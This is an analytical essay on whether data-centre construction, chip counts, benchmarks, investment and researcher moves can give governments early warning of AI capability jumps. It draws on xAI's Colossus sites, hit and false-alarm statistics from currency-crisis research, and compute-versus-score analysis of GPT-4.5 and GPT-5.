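# Compute, benchmarks, investment and talent flows as early indicators of AI capability jumps

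## What a warning indicator has to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies build their most capable systems by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, in data centres that need land, power and a lot of money. A frontier model is a system at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Many new frontier models improve on their predecessors about as much as earlier releases would suggest. Some improve much more, and governments would like to know about these larger advances before the models are in use. Four kinds of evidence might help them: data on chips and data centres, scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which researchers compare models), investment, and researchers' moves between employers.

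A leading indicator is a measurable quantity that changes before the thing one wants to predict. Building permits, for example, rise before the number of finished houses does. The years 2024 to 2026 provide enough cases to examine whether chip orders or funding rounds similarly change before AI capability does, though perhaps not enough to settle the question.

### Why governments want advance notice

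Before chatbots were widely used, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that technical progress had repeatedly caught governments off guard. Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge and Clark at Anthropic, an AI developer. They cited the rapid spread of facial recognition and deepfakes (convincing fake video). Governments usually responded by convening a group of experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow and too ad hoc. Governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but they had nothing comparable for AI.

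They proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI and then monitor it by repeating the measurements, so that changes stand out. They expected this to work because the technologies then troubling governments had been in research and development for well over a decade. They also cited scaling laws, which link a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, as a rough guide to systems that nobody had yet built.

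Much of what Whittlestone and Clark wanted to watch was AI's output, such as research papers, benchmark results and products on the market. But they also suggested that inputs, including computing, data, funding and research networks, may sometimes give earlier warning than performance figures do. They offered no test of how often this happens. One of their suggested pilot projects was to track which actors control the talent, computing resources and data.

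*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument for one input, computing power ("compute"). It says policymakers need visibility, which it defines as the ability to understand who develops and uses AI, how they do so, and which of them matter most at the frontier. Without it, policymakers cannot anticipate problems, notice that a firm has broken a safety law or check that another country is keeping an agreement. Compute can help provide this visibility because it is physical. Data and algorithms copy easily and leave little trace, whereas a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in one place and a lot of electricity, and only a handful of firms control key steps in making those chips.

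Governments should monitor AI development rather than wait to examine products as they reach the market, because a model can do damage before its release. It can cause harm inside the company that made it, and a thief or foreign state may obtain a copy, which needs comparatively little hardware to run. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets an even earlier deadline, arguing that governments should know when to restrain development before anyone builds a system capable of automating AI research. It also warns that, without visibility into development, a catastrophically dangerous model could reach the public before officials knew it existed.

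False warnings also do harm. Sastry and colleagues recall the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength produced dangerous political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. A government that misreads a rival's data centre could repeat the error, so an indicator that catches every advance is still inadequate if it also gives false alarms.

### From financing to published scores

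Sastry and colleagues divide the life of a model into design, training, enhancement and deployment. Early warning must also cover the investment and construction that come before design. The table shows the whole sequence for one model.

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider might find |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | The developer raises money or commits its own profits | Investment: funding rounds, loans, capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) |
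| Site | A builder secures land, power and cooling | Chips and data centres: permits, grid applications, satellite images |
| Chips | Suppliers deliver the chips and engineers connect them | Chips and data centres: suppliers' sales, company statements |
| Training | The model learns from very large bodies of text, code and images | Chips and data centres: rough estimates of the computing involved |
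| Further training | The developer refines the model, for instance with human feedback | Very little |
| Internal use | Employees work with the model | Leaks, or the company's own statements |
| Outside tests | Selected evaluators probe the model's abilities and dangers | Benchmarks and special tests, often confidential until release |
| General release | Customers gain access | The announcement; later, revenue |
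| Published scores | The developer and independent groups publish results | Benchmarks |

Researcher movements have no row of their own because people matter at every stage. They matter most in design, where a new idea can change what a given amount of computing achieves. The standard example is the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. According to Sastry and colleagues, its inventors used about as much data and computing as had been available before. Nobody could have predicted it by counting chips. Someone following its inventors' careers might have had a better chance, but knowing which careers to follow would have taken a good deal of insight.

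Real projects are less orderly than the table. A single site may serve several models, and a developer may train on one half of it while still building the other. Many developers rent their chips, so the owner of a building and the maker of the model inside it can be different companies. The same chips can also be used for both training and inference. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to make a model, and inference compute is what the finished model uses when it runs, including any long reasoning before an answer. The two uses look alike from the air. A data centre's operator can often tell them apart, because a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. Outsiders rarely have that information.

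### Three targets

A government that asks for warning of "AI progress" may mean any of three things, and evidence that helps with one can be useless for another.

A government may want to know how capable the best models will be in a year or two if current trends continue. For this, it needs only industry-wide figures on how much computing power is being added, how much money is coming in, and how steeply benchmark scores have risen. The figures don't need to identify individual developers. Whittlestone and Clark compared this kind of forecast to Moore's Law, the long-running trend in the price of computing, which let officials plan for machines that did not yet exist.

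A capability jump is harder to foresee than progress that follows the trend. It is an advance on a stated measure that is clearly larger than the existing trend predicted for that date. The measure might be the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. It might also be a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model can jump on one measure and stay on trend on the other. Fast progress alone is not a jump. If a measure has doubled every six months for three years and the next model lands on that curve, the result may alarm people, but they could have predicted it by extending the curve.

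Research on financial crises offers a model for "clearly larger". Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, a study for the US Federal Reserve, needed a rule for when a country had suffered a currency crisis, meaning a sharp fall in its currency, a drain of its foreign reserves, or both. She combined the two movements into a monthly index of pressure and declared a crisis whenever the index rose more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average for that country. A similar rule for AI would read:

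jump if (actual score − score the trend predicts) > k × σ

Here σ is the typical distance of earlier frontier models from the trend line, and k is how many of those distances a model must be from the line to count as exceptional, a threshold agreed in advance. An analyst has to fit the trend to earlier models only, or the jump will pull the line towards itself and look smaller than it is. The choice of k is a matter of judgement. Edison used 2.5, which she admitted was somewhat arbitrary; earlier researchers had used 3, and she found that the lower figure identified more crises. Comparable AI scores cover only a few years, so σ is uncertain too, and results near the threshold will be hard to classify.

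The remaining target is a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping to design a pathogen. A model might be exactly on trend in general and still become dangerous in one domain. Sastry and colleagues regard compute as a good high-level proxy for the risk from general-purpose frontier systems, but not necessarily for narrow abilities, since specialised systems can do impressive things with far less of it. Detecting a dangerous ability therefore requires testing for it directly, and the tests are weak. *The Closing Window* describes AI threat modelling as a young field and notes that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities.

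### Four criteria

Lead time is the time between the date an outsider could first read a signal and the model's general release. An earlier limited release, or known use inside the company, needs its own date, because some of the harm a government fears could begin then. A signal that appears twelve months before general release might appear only six months before employees start to rely on the model.

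A signal's resolution is how precisely a reader can tell from it which developer is about to advance, in which capability, by how much and when. An observer may be able to identify the owner of a half-built data centre and roughly estimate its size, but can't tell from it what the eventual model will be good at. A confidential test result can show almost exactly which capability is involved, but only once the model exists. Earlier evidence should therefore be less precise, and the exceptions are the interesting cases.

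Manipulability is how easily an interested party can make a signal misleading. A company may want to look stronger to investors and weaker to regulators. The cost of the deception matters most. An optimistic announcement costs almost nothing, while Sastry and colleagues note that hiding a large data centre underground is conceivable but would add significantly to the expense.

Signals can also become less reliable without anybody cheating. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, warned that a successful warning system might stop working once published, because governments and lenders would react to it and avert the predicted crises. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* adds that traders who believe a warning may instead cause the crisis. Neither effect applies exactly to AI, but a developer who knows that officials count its chips has a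 reason to change how it reports them.

An indicator is publicly available if people can read the evidence for it without legal powers or the developer's consent. Whittlestone and Clark deliberately kept to such evidence and asked for no more corporate information than an ordinary customer could get. Sastry and colleagues propose four ways to use computing to gain visibility. Only one relies on public information, and they consider it too coarse on its own because it gives only a rough sense of which actors have a lot of computing power. The other three, compulsory reporting, an international chip registry and privacy-preserving monitoring of how chips are used, depend on law or on cooperation from industry.

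### Hits, misses and false alarms

These criteria describe a signal but don't show whether it is reliable, which has to be tested by counting how often it was right. Economists developed a convenient way of counting in the 1990s, after a run of currency crises in Europe and Latin America. *The Twin Crises* (Kaminsky and Reinhart, 1996) found that banking problems help to predict a currency crisis, but not the reverse. The signals approach grew out of this work. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) applied it to a set of monthly economic series, counting a signal whenever a series crossed a threshold and then checking whether a crisis followed within 24 months.

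With "jump" in place of "crisis", every period falls into one of four cells:

| | A jump follows within the window | No jump follows |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A: hit | B: false alarm |
| No signal | C: miss | D: correct silence |

The hit rate is A/(A+C), the share of pre-jump periods with a signal. The false-alarm rate is B/(B+D), the share of quiet periods with a signal. Dividing the second by the first gives the noise-to-signal ratio:

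noise-to-signal ratio = [B/(B+D)] ÷ [A/(A+C)]

A perfect indicator scores 0, and one that scores 1 is worthless because its signals are as common in quiet periods as before a jump. The economists set each threshold relative to a country's own history, which seems sensible for AI companies too, since an order for 50,000 chips may be routine for one developer and unheard of for another.

In an invented example, an office watches five developers for eight quarters, which makes 40 observations. Two jumps occur, and the office counts the four quarters before each as pre-jump, so 8 observations belong in the left-hand column and 32 in the right. Its indicator, say a sudden rise in chip purchases, gives a signal in 6 of the 8 pre-jump quarters and in 8 of the other 32. The hit rate is 75 percent, the false-alarm rate 25 percent and the noise-to-signal ratio 0.33. Only 6 of the 14 signals preceded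 a jump, so an official who acted on every one would have been wrong more often than right, even though these figures look respectable.

It gets worse if jumps are rarer. Suppose the office extends its watch to twenty developers and the fifteen newcomers produce no jumps. There are now 152 quiet observations, and at the same false-alarm rate 38 of them bring a signal. The noise-to-signal ratio has not moved, but only 6 signals in 44, or 14 percent, now precede a jump. The cells of the table are related as follows:

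A/B = [(A+C)/(B+D)] ÷ noise-to-signal ratio

The odds that a signal is genuine equal the prior odds of a jump divided by the noise-to-signal ratio. A ratio of 0.33 therefore roughly triples the odds, so a jump that was very unlikely before the signal is still unlikely after it.

Research on financial crises supports this. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, tested indicators on 29 banking crises and 87 currency crises. The gap between domestic and foreign real interest rates gave a signal before every banking crisis for which they had data. But its noise-to-signal ratio was 0.73, and only about 16 percent of its signals came before a crisis, about four percentage points more than the roughly 12 percent expected for months picked at random.

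The noise-to-signal ratio can also make an indicator that almost never gives a signal look excellent. Berg and Pattillo fitted a composite warning model, built on the signals approach, to data up to April 1995 and tested how it would have done in the run-up to the Asian crisis of 1997. When they treated any estimated crisis probability above 25 percent as an alarm, the model produced 31 hits, 91 misses, 52 false alarms and 286 correct silences. It missed three quarters of the pre-crisis observations, and 63 percent of its alarms were false, although it still beat guesswork. Raising the threshold to 50 percent left 5 hits and one false alarm. This cut the noise-to-signal ratio from about 0.61 to 0.07, but the model now missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis observations. The sensible threshold depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking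 crises* (2013), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, starts from this point.

Counting periods can also mislead. In Edison's data, the real exchange rate had the best ratio but ranked fifteenth by the share of crises in which it gave at least one signal. It signaled for long stretches before several crises, with each period counting as a hit, but gave no signal before many others. Lead time also needs a separate column. *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) points out that its ranking treats a signal twelve months before a crisis the same as one a month before.

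### Famous cases and hindsight

The best-documented episodes in AI are well documented because something remarkable happened, so they can fill the left-hand column of the table, the hits and misses, but leave the right-hand column nearly empty. Few histories cover data centres that filled up with chips and produced an ordinary model, or expensive hires who changed nothing. Without those cases, nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate, however many famous jumps they study. To calculate one, an analyst would have to choose a list of developers and a period in advance, then record every signal, including those that no jump followed.

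Edison faced a milder form of the problem, because countries usually entered studies like hers only if they had had at least one crisis. She thought this bias was small in a large and varied sample. Her data also included all of each country's calm months, while a collection of celebrated AI models includes no comparable quiet periods.

A patient search through past data will also turn up indicators that fit by luck, because there are always many candidates and few events to explain. Berg and Pattillo gave this as their reason for testing the models on crises that the models' builders had not yet seen. The record of past crises can also change. When Edison tried to reproduce the results of Kaminsky and colleagues from the same IMF source about two years later, she counted 70 crises where they had counted 72, and a different indicator ranked first by the share of crises it signaled.

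Similarly, after an AI model surprises people, they remember the one rumour that predicted it and forget the many that predicted something else. A partial defence is to date each signal from the day an outsider could first have read it, and to ask what a reasonable person would have concluded then. For example, a permit filed in March but unavailable outside the planning office until September should be dated September.

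## Construction and chip data in the case of xAI's Colossus

xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, develops the Grok models and trains them in its own data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and some sources now call the business SpaceXAI. The case suits a first test of chip and construction data because xAI builds very large sites, builds them fast and talks about them in public. At first it also had them to itself, so an outsider could reasonably link one building to one developer's next model. By 2026 that link had broken.

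### Public traces and release dates

The first site, Colossus 1, occupies a former Electrolux factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based on satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, dates the start of work to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. The Memphis chamber of commerce announced the project on 5 June. The investment firm BOND, citing dates from xAI, reports that the cluster ran its first job on 30 August, 122 days after construction began. Epoch AI's count is that 100,000 H100 chips were in place by 2 September. xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 and Grok 4 on 9 July.

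Grok 3 came out 299 days after the road, 257 days after the announcement and 168 days after the full cluster. The 257 days are the fairest measure of lead time because, although satellite images from April existed, nobody had much reason to study a disused factory in Memphis before the announcement. Epoch AI did not open its public database of such sites until November 2025, after both models were out.

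xAI's speed also cut the notice that outsiders received. Epoch AI says that xAI had to build the cluster before it could train Grok 3, and that a data centre on this scale usually takes one to two years. At that pace, with the same 168 days from full cluster to release, the start of construction would have come at least 17 months before the model instead of ten.

The permit for Colossus 1's gas turbines came later still, in July 2025, five months after Grok 3's release. For Colossus 2, xAI installed turbines across the state border in Mississippi, and the first chips were running by October 2025. According to Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects, Mississippi did not issue an air permit for 41 permanent generators until March 2026. In mid-May, satellite images showed about 59 other turbines at the site, with a combined capacity of 1.3 gigawatts (GW), but none of the permitted generators.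 The Decoder reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency found xAI had run turbines in violation of federal law. An office that relied on permits would have learned of both sites only after the chips were running.

Colossus 2 has a longer and less conclusive record. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to 28 February 2025 and the first working cluster to October that year. In May 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) quoted SpaceX's S-1, the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public, in which the company said that Grok 5 was being trained at the site. In September 2026 xAI was still releasing models in the Grok 4 series. The lead time from land clearing to Grok 5 had passed 18 months without a release, and the construction record does not show how much of Colossus 2 was used for the Grok models released in between.

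### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts use satellite images to estimate a data centre's computing power. They learn of a site from news, company announcements, social media or other databases, then look for it in the images. An AI data centre resembles a warehouse except for its rows of cooling units, its backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. To count the fans on a cooling unit, the analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

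They count fans because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that the type of unit, the number and width of its fans and its floor area give an estimate of the heat it can remove. Two formulas follow:

IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

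total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment can draw. The overhead in the first formula allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole facility's power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. Air-quality permits can be used as a cross-check because they list diesel generators and their size, but some of the largest sites have much less backup power than they need at full load.

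The next step is to work out which chips are inside. If nobody has disclosed them, the analysts look at what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier and assume those chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and IT overheads)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the peak speed of one H100 in calculations with 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses.

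For Colossus 2 the calculation can start from the chips. The S-1 describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors, a later Nvidia design, with 210 megawatts (MW) of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers and multiplies by 1.14 to include the remaining IT equipment, which gives 239 MW. Each GB200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster comes to 278,000 H100-equivalents. An image from 8 September 2025, eight months before the filing, already showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. This is within a fifth of the 239 MW estimate and is probably the best result for imagery in this case.

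### How wrong the estimates can be

The same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how hard it runs, so manufacturers' specifications allow for a true capacity between half and twice the model's estimate. Checks against known sites suggest smaller errors. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, while the water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 MW. The estimate for a second site with a known capacity was about as close. Where the only comparison was another estimate, such as one based on chip numbers, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 percent of it.

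These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy because Epoch AI tuned the model using the reference data. Epoch AI says in a footnote that the largest error was higher before this tuning. Its general estimate is more cautious, with IT power expected to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. When the analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans.

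Estimates of when a data center begins operating also contain errors. Epoch AI assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which leaves time to install racks and connect the network. If cooling or power is still missing by then, it waits for evidence of both. The rule could not have dated Colossus 1, because the building already had a roof when xAI arrived. Epoch AI expects its dates to be accurate to within three months 80 percent of the time for sites that set a size record, and to within six months for other sites. Six months is longer than the time between the completion of the Colossus cluster and the release of Grok 3.

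The estimates can also change abruptly. In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Three days later it listed the site at 1,246 MW, and Meta's Prometheus site, previously outside the top five, had moved into fourth place. xAI is unlikely to have added 300 MW in three days. More probably, the analysts had belatedly recorded work already finished, in which case an official reading the database on the earlier date would have seen an outdated figure.

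The database's coverage has grown quickly since it opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15 percent of the world's AI computing. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered an estimated 44 percent across 86 sites. The November estimate is 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent, so Epoch AI does not know precisely how much it is missing. Most of the sites are in the United States, and those below 100 MW are hard to find. Some of the growth in the tracked total must come from a wider search rather than new construction.

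This problem affects the record for the largest single site less, because very large sites are hard to overlook. Epoch AI finds that the record, measured in computing capacity, has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The estimate rests on ten observations, and varying the data within their expected errors gave doubling times of roughly five to ten months. Measured in electrical power, the record doubles more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Neither trend gives a reason to expect a jump from one developer.

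### From a site to a training run

A site's capacity sets a limit on the model that its owner can train there. Training compute is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed achieved in practice (utilisation), times the length of the run in seconds. For Colossus 1 in late 2024, with 40 percent utilisation and a run of 90 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

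Epoch AI estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, about 50 percent more than the result above. A run of 133 days, or 148,000 chips running for 90 days, would account for the difference. The web page *Power & grid demand* reproduces a version of Epoch AI's model table with a lower figure for Grok 3, about 3.2 × 10²⁶, which is almost exactly the result above. The agreement is partly luck, since nobody outside the company could have known in advance that 90 days and 40 percent were good guesses.

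It is fairer to judge the construction data by the range of estimates it allowed. At the low end, a 60-day run at 30 percent utilisation gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the high end, xAI could have used every chip from 30 August until the release. The company said it doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days, which gives 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. Both estimates for Grok 3 fall within this range, but the upper limit is more than five times the lower one. Epoch AI also dates the 200,000 chips to February 2025, some eleven weeks later than xAI's statement implies, which would lower the upper limit.

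Mixing up number formats can also make a compute estimate double or half what it should be. The round figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second is roughly an H100's peak with 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI's H100-equivalents use the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high.

Utilisation may be the weakest assumption, since satellite images cannot show whether chips are busy or idle. In May 2026 ActuIA, a French AI news site, relayed a report that xAI was using its chips at only 11 percent of capacity. If a training run were that inefficient, the same 100,000 chips would perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, little more than a quarter of the figure above. The 11 percent may well describe the whole fleet, including idle chips, so it shouldn't replace the 40 percent assumed for Grok 3.

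By June 2026 Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If xAI used the entire site to train one model for 90 days, the same calculation gives 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eleven times the result for Colossus 1.

### Announced, projected and actual construction

On 17 January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 GW in April. The site had cooling for only about 350 MW, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported by 3DTested. SpaceX's own filing later supported the lower figure. It put the first cluster at 210 MW, and Epoch AI dates the second, of 220 MW, to April. Musk had overstated the site's size roughly threefold. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended filing of June 2026, still calls Colossus II part of a "gigawatt-scale" cluster, but its glossary applies the term to anything *designed* for about a gigawatt. Cooling is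 harder to fake than a claim in a post, because xAI would have had to buy hundreds of megawatts of equipment.

On 4 November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected when five American sites would reach 1 GW of total facility power. The table compares those dates with Epoch AI's later estimates, converted from IT power to facility power with its standard ratios of 1.2 and 1.4. Only computing capacity was available for New Carlisle and for Abilene in May, so their power is scaled from the November 2026 figures.

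| Site | Projected to reach 1 GW | Later estimates of facility power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | About 715 MW on 9 February, 1,050 MW by 23 March | Up to two months late |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | About 690 MW on 6 April, 1,320 MW by 15 June | One to four months late |
| Fayetteville, also called Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, "borderline" | About 760 MW in late November | Not reached |
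| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | About 810 MW in late November | Not reached |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 500 to 580 MW on 23 May, 990 to 1,150 MW by 6 November | Reached or nearly so, perhaps four months late |

No site was clearly early. The individual results are uncertain, because multiplying the capacity estimate by 1.4 could put either of the two unfinished sites above 1 GW, and because the comparison judges Epoch AI by its own later estimates. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* also notes a disagreement between rival trackers. Epoch AI had New Carlisle reaching 1 GW first, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Even so, all five projections erred towards optimism, which is hard to attribute to chance.

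Other forecasts from the same announcement were more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and by late November its estimate was 1.475 million. It expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in March and put the site at 450,000 H100-equivalents on 16 April. However, the site's expected completion has slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

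The companies' own schedules are more contentious. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* relays a Financial Times report on data from SynMax, a firm that analyses satellite images. The data suggested that major projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others would miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies denied being behind schedule. SynMax has an interest in the dispute too, since it sells construction data to investors. Its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) presents delays as a risk to earnings.

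Some delays are easy to verify. In an earlier count, SynMax found that over 8 GW of the 35 GW due in 2025 and 2026 was running late, and it identified sites with no construction at all. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that the data firm Sightline Climate had similarly found no sign of construction for up to 11 GW of capacity announced for 2026. Because builds usually take 12 to 18 months, almost none of it could open that year. SemiAnalysis replied that such forecasts take unfounded announcements at face value. Counting sites that companies never seriously intended to build would overstate the delays.

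Sites already under way are harder to judge. Epoch AI found no operating capacity in April 2026 at OpenAI's planned site in Shackelford County, Texas, but the developer had promised the first building only for late 2026. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe had aimed for 1.2 GW by 2026, and the November estimates are close to that. The slippage in the table therefore makes SynMax's general finding plausible, but it does not prove that any particular company missed its own deadline. For early warning, it is sensible to start counting when builders break ground and to treat an announcement without construction as very weak evidence.

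### Who used the chips

In 2025 SemiAnalysis judged that xAI was positioned to "leapfrog most rivals again on compute" and could be training large models at full scale on Colossus 2 early in 2026. The forecast about the site held up well, and in September 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest operational AI data centre by Epoch AI's figures. Yet xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Ranking developers by their largest data centre would therefore have wrongly put xAI first.

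Part of the explanation is that xAI had begun renting out its computing capacity. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity at Colossus 1, more than 220,000 chips and 300 MW. The agreements also covered capacity at Colossus 2, and according to the S-1, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Cursor, which makes programming software, also used Colossus 2. Either party could end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice, so xAI could get the chips back, or lose Anthropic as a customer, much faster than anyone could build replacement capacity.

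Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic had been using all of Colossus 1 for two weeks by 15 June, but this was not visible from above. In an image from that day, Epoch AI saw no major changes since February apart from some solar panels.

Anthropic seems to have wanted the capacity mainly for inference. TechInformed reports that the company intended to improve service for its Claude subscribers and doubled usage limits for its programming tool at the same time. The same chips could train a model later, so an observer can't simply exclude them from estimates of Anthropic's training capacity.

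Counting the chips by user gives a different result. Epoch AI names Anthropic as the only user of New Carlisle and of two Amazon sites in Mississippi. Together with Colossus 1, these sites had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, against 1.1 million at Colossus 2, which xAI was sharing with two other companies. Anthropic was therefore ahead of xAI even without counting Anthropic's share of Colossus 2. The count by user puts the two developers in the right order, though it doesn't show whether more computing also means a more capable model. It also requires knowing who rents what, and Epoch AI warns that such arrangements are often secret.

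### Case record

Colossus 1 was a correct early sign of a large training run. By September 2026, when the record ends, Colossus 2 had not yet been followed by the model its size seemed to indicate, so it is an unresolved signal rather than a false alarm.

| Date | Kind of evidence | What it showed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | Site | New road at a disused factory, owner not apparent | 299 days before Grok 3 |
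| 5 June 2024 | Public announcement | xAI's project in Memphis | 257 days before Grok 3 |
| 2 September 2024 | Chips | 100,000 H100s in place | 168 days before Grok 3 |
| 17 February 2025 | Chips | About 200,000 H100-equivalents in use | Day of Grok 3's release, 142 days before Grok 4 |
| 28 February 2025 | Site | Land clearing at Colossus 2 | Grok 5 still unreleased 18 months later |
| July 2025 | Permit | Gas turbines at Colossus 1 | Five months after Grok 3, same month as Grok 4 |
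| 8 September 2025 | Site | Cooling for about 200 MW at Colossus 2 | Eight months before the company's filing |
| 17 January 2026 | Company statement | Musk's claim of 1 GW, against cooling for about 350 MW | Misleading when made |
| May 2026 | Investment | Anthropic's lease, and a filing that placed Grok 5's training at Colossus 2 | Before Grok 5, release date unknown |
| September 2026 | Benchmarks | Grok 4.7 at 46, Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 | After both releases |

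## Training compute in the cases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Most evidence on language models released up to early 2025 suggests that more training compute produces a better model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was an exception, because it was stronger than GPT-4.5, released that February, but probably took less compute to train.

### How far compute explains scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered training compute and benchmark scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of the difference between models came from compute and how much from better methods, including the private methods of particular companies. The scores are from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Their equation is:

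ln[y ÷ (1 − y)] = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

Here y is the share of questions a model answers correctly, corrected for guessing. C is training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of words and word fragments in the training data. The period term covers techniques that spread through the whole industry, the developer term covers one company's lasting advantages, and the residual covers whatever is specific to a single model. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It works better than the raw score, which can't pass 100 percent and so rises less with extra compute near the top.

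Mertens and colleagues estimate b at 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A score of 70 percent means odds of 7 to 3, or log-odds of 0.85. Adding 0.79 gives 1.64, or about 84 percent. Another tenfold increase would raise the score to 92 percent. The effect may be weaker for larger models, which matter most here. Among the larger half of the 122 models from major developers, b is only 0.47, and the first tenfold increase raises the score from 70 to 79 percent.

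To see what drove progress at the frontier, they compared the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best model of their last period, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30 to 85 percent, while training compute rose almost 5,000-fold by their figures. Techniques shared across the industry had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. They calculated that compute explained 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's, which they summarise as 80 to 90 percent.

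That result depends heavily on the estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues used a figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Under the assumptions used above for Colossus 1 (40 percent utilisation and 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip), this comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The LifeArchitect.ai figure is about seven times the top of that range.

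Based on the original figures, compute accounts for a gain of 2.9 in log-odds between the two models, which is more than the whole improvement of 2.5. Based on Epoch AI's range, it accounts for a gain of between 1.7 and 2.3, or roughly 70 to 90 percent of the improvement. Compute would still be the largest factor, but something else must have contributed.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any LifeArchitect.ai estimates and still found that compute dominated. The best late model in that version is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Its compute figure appears to count all 671 billion parameters, but the model uses only about 37 billion at a time. Counting only those would make the figure about 18 times smaller, so the check supports the conclusion less than it seems to.

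### Efficiency varies more than compute does

Knowing that compute drove most of the progress over two years doesn't help much in predicting the next model. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32 percent of the variation in performance, while 47 percent is specific to the individual model.

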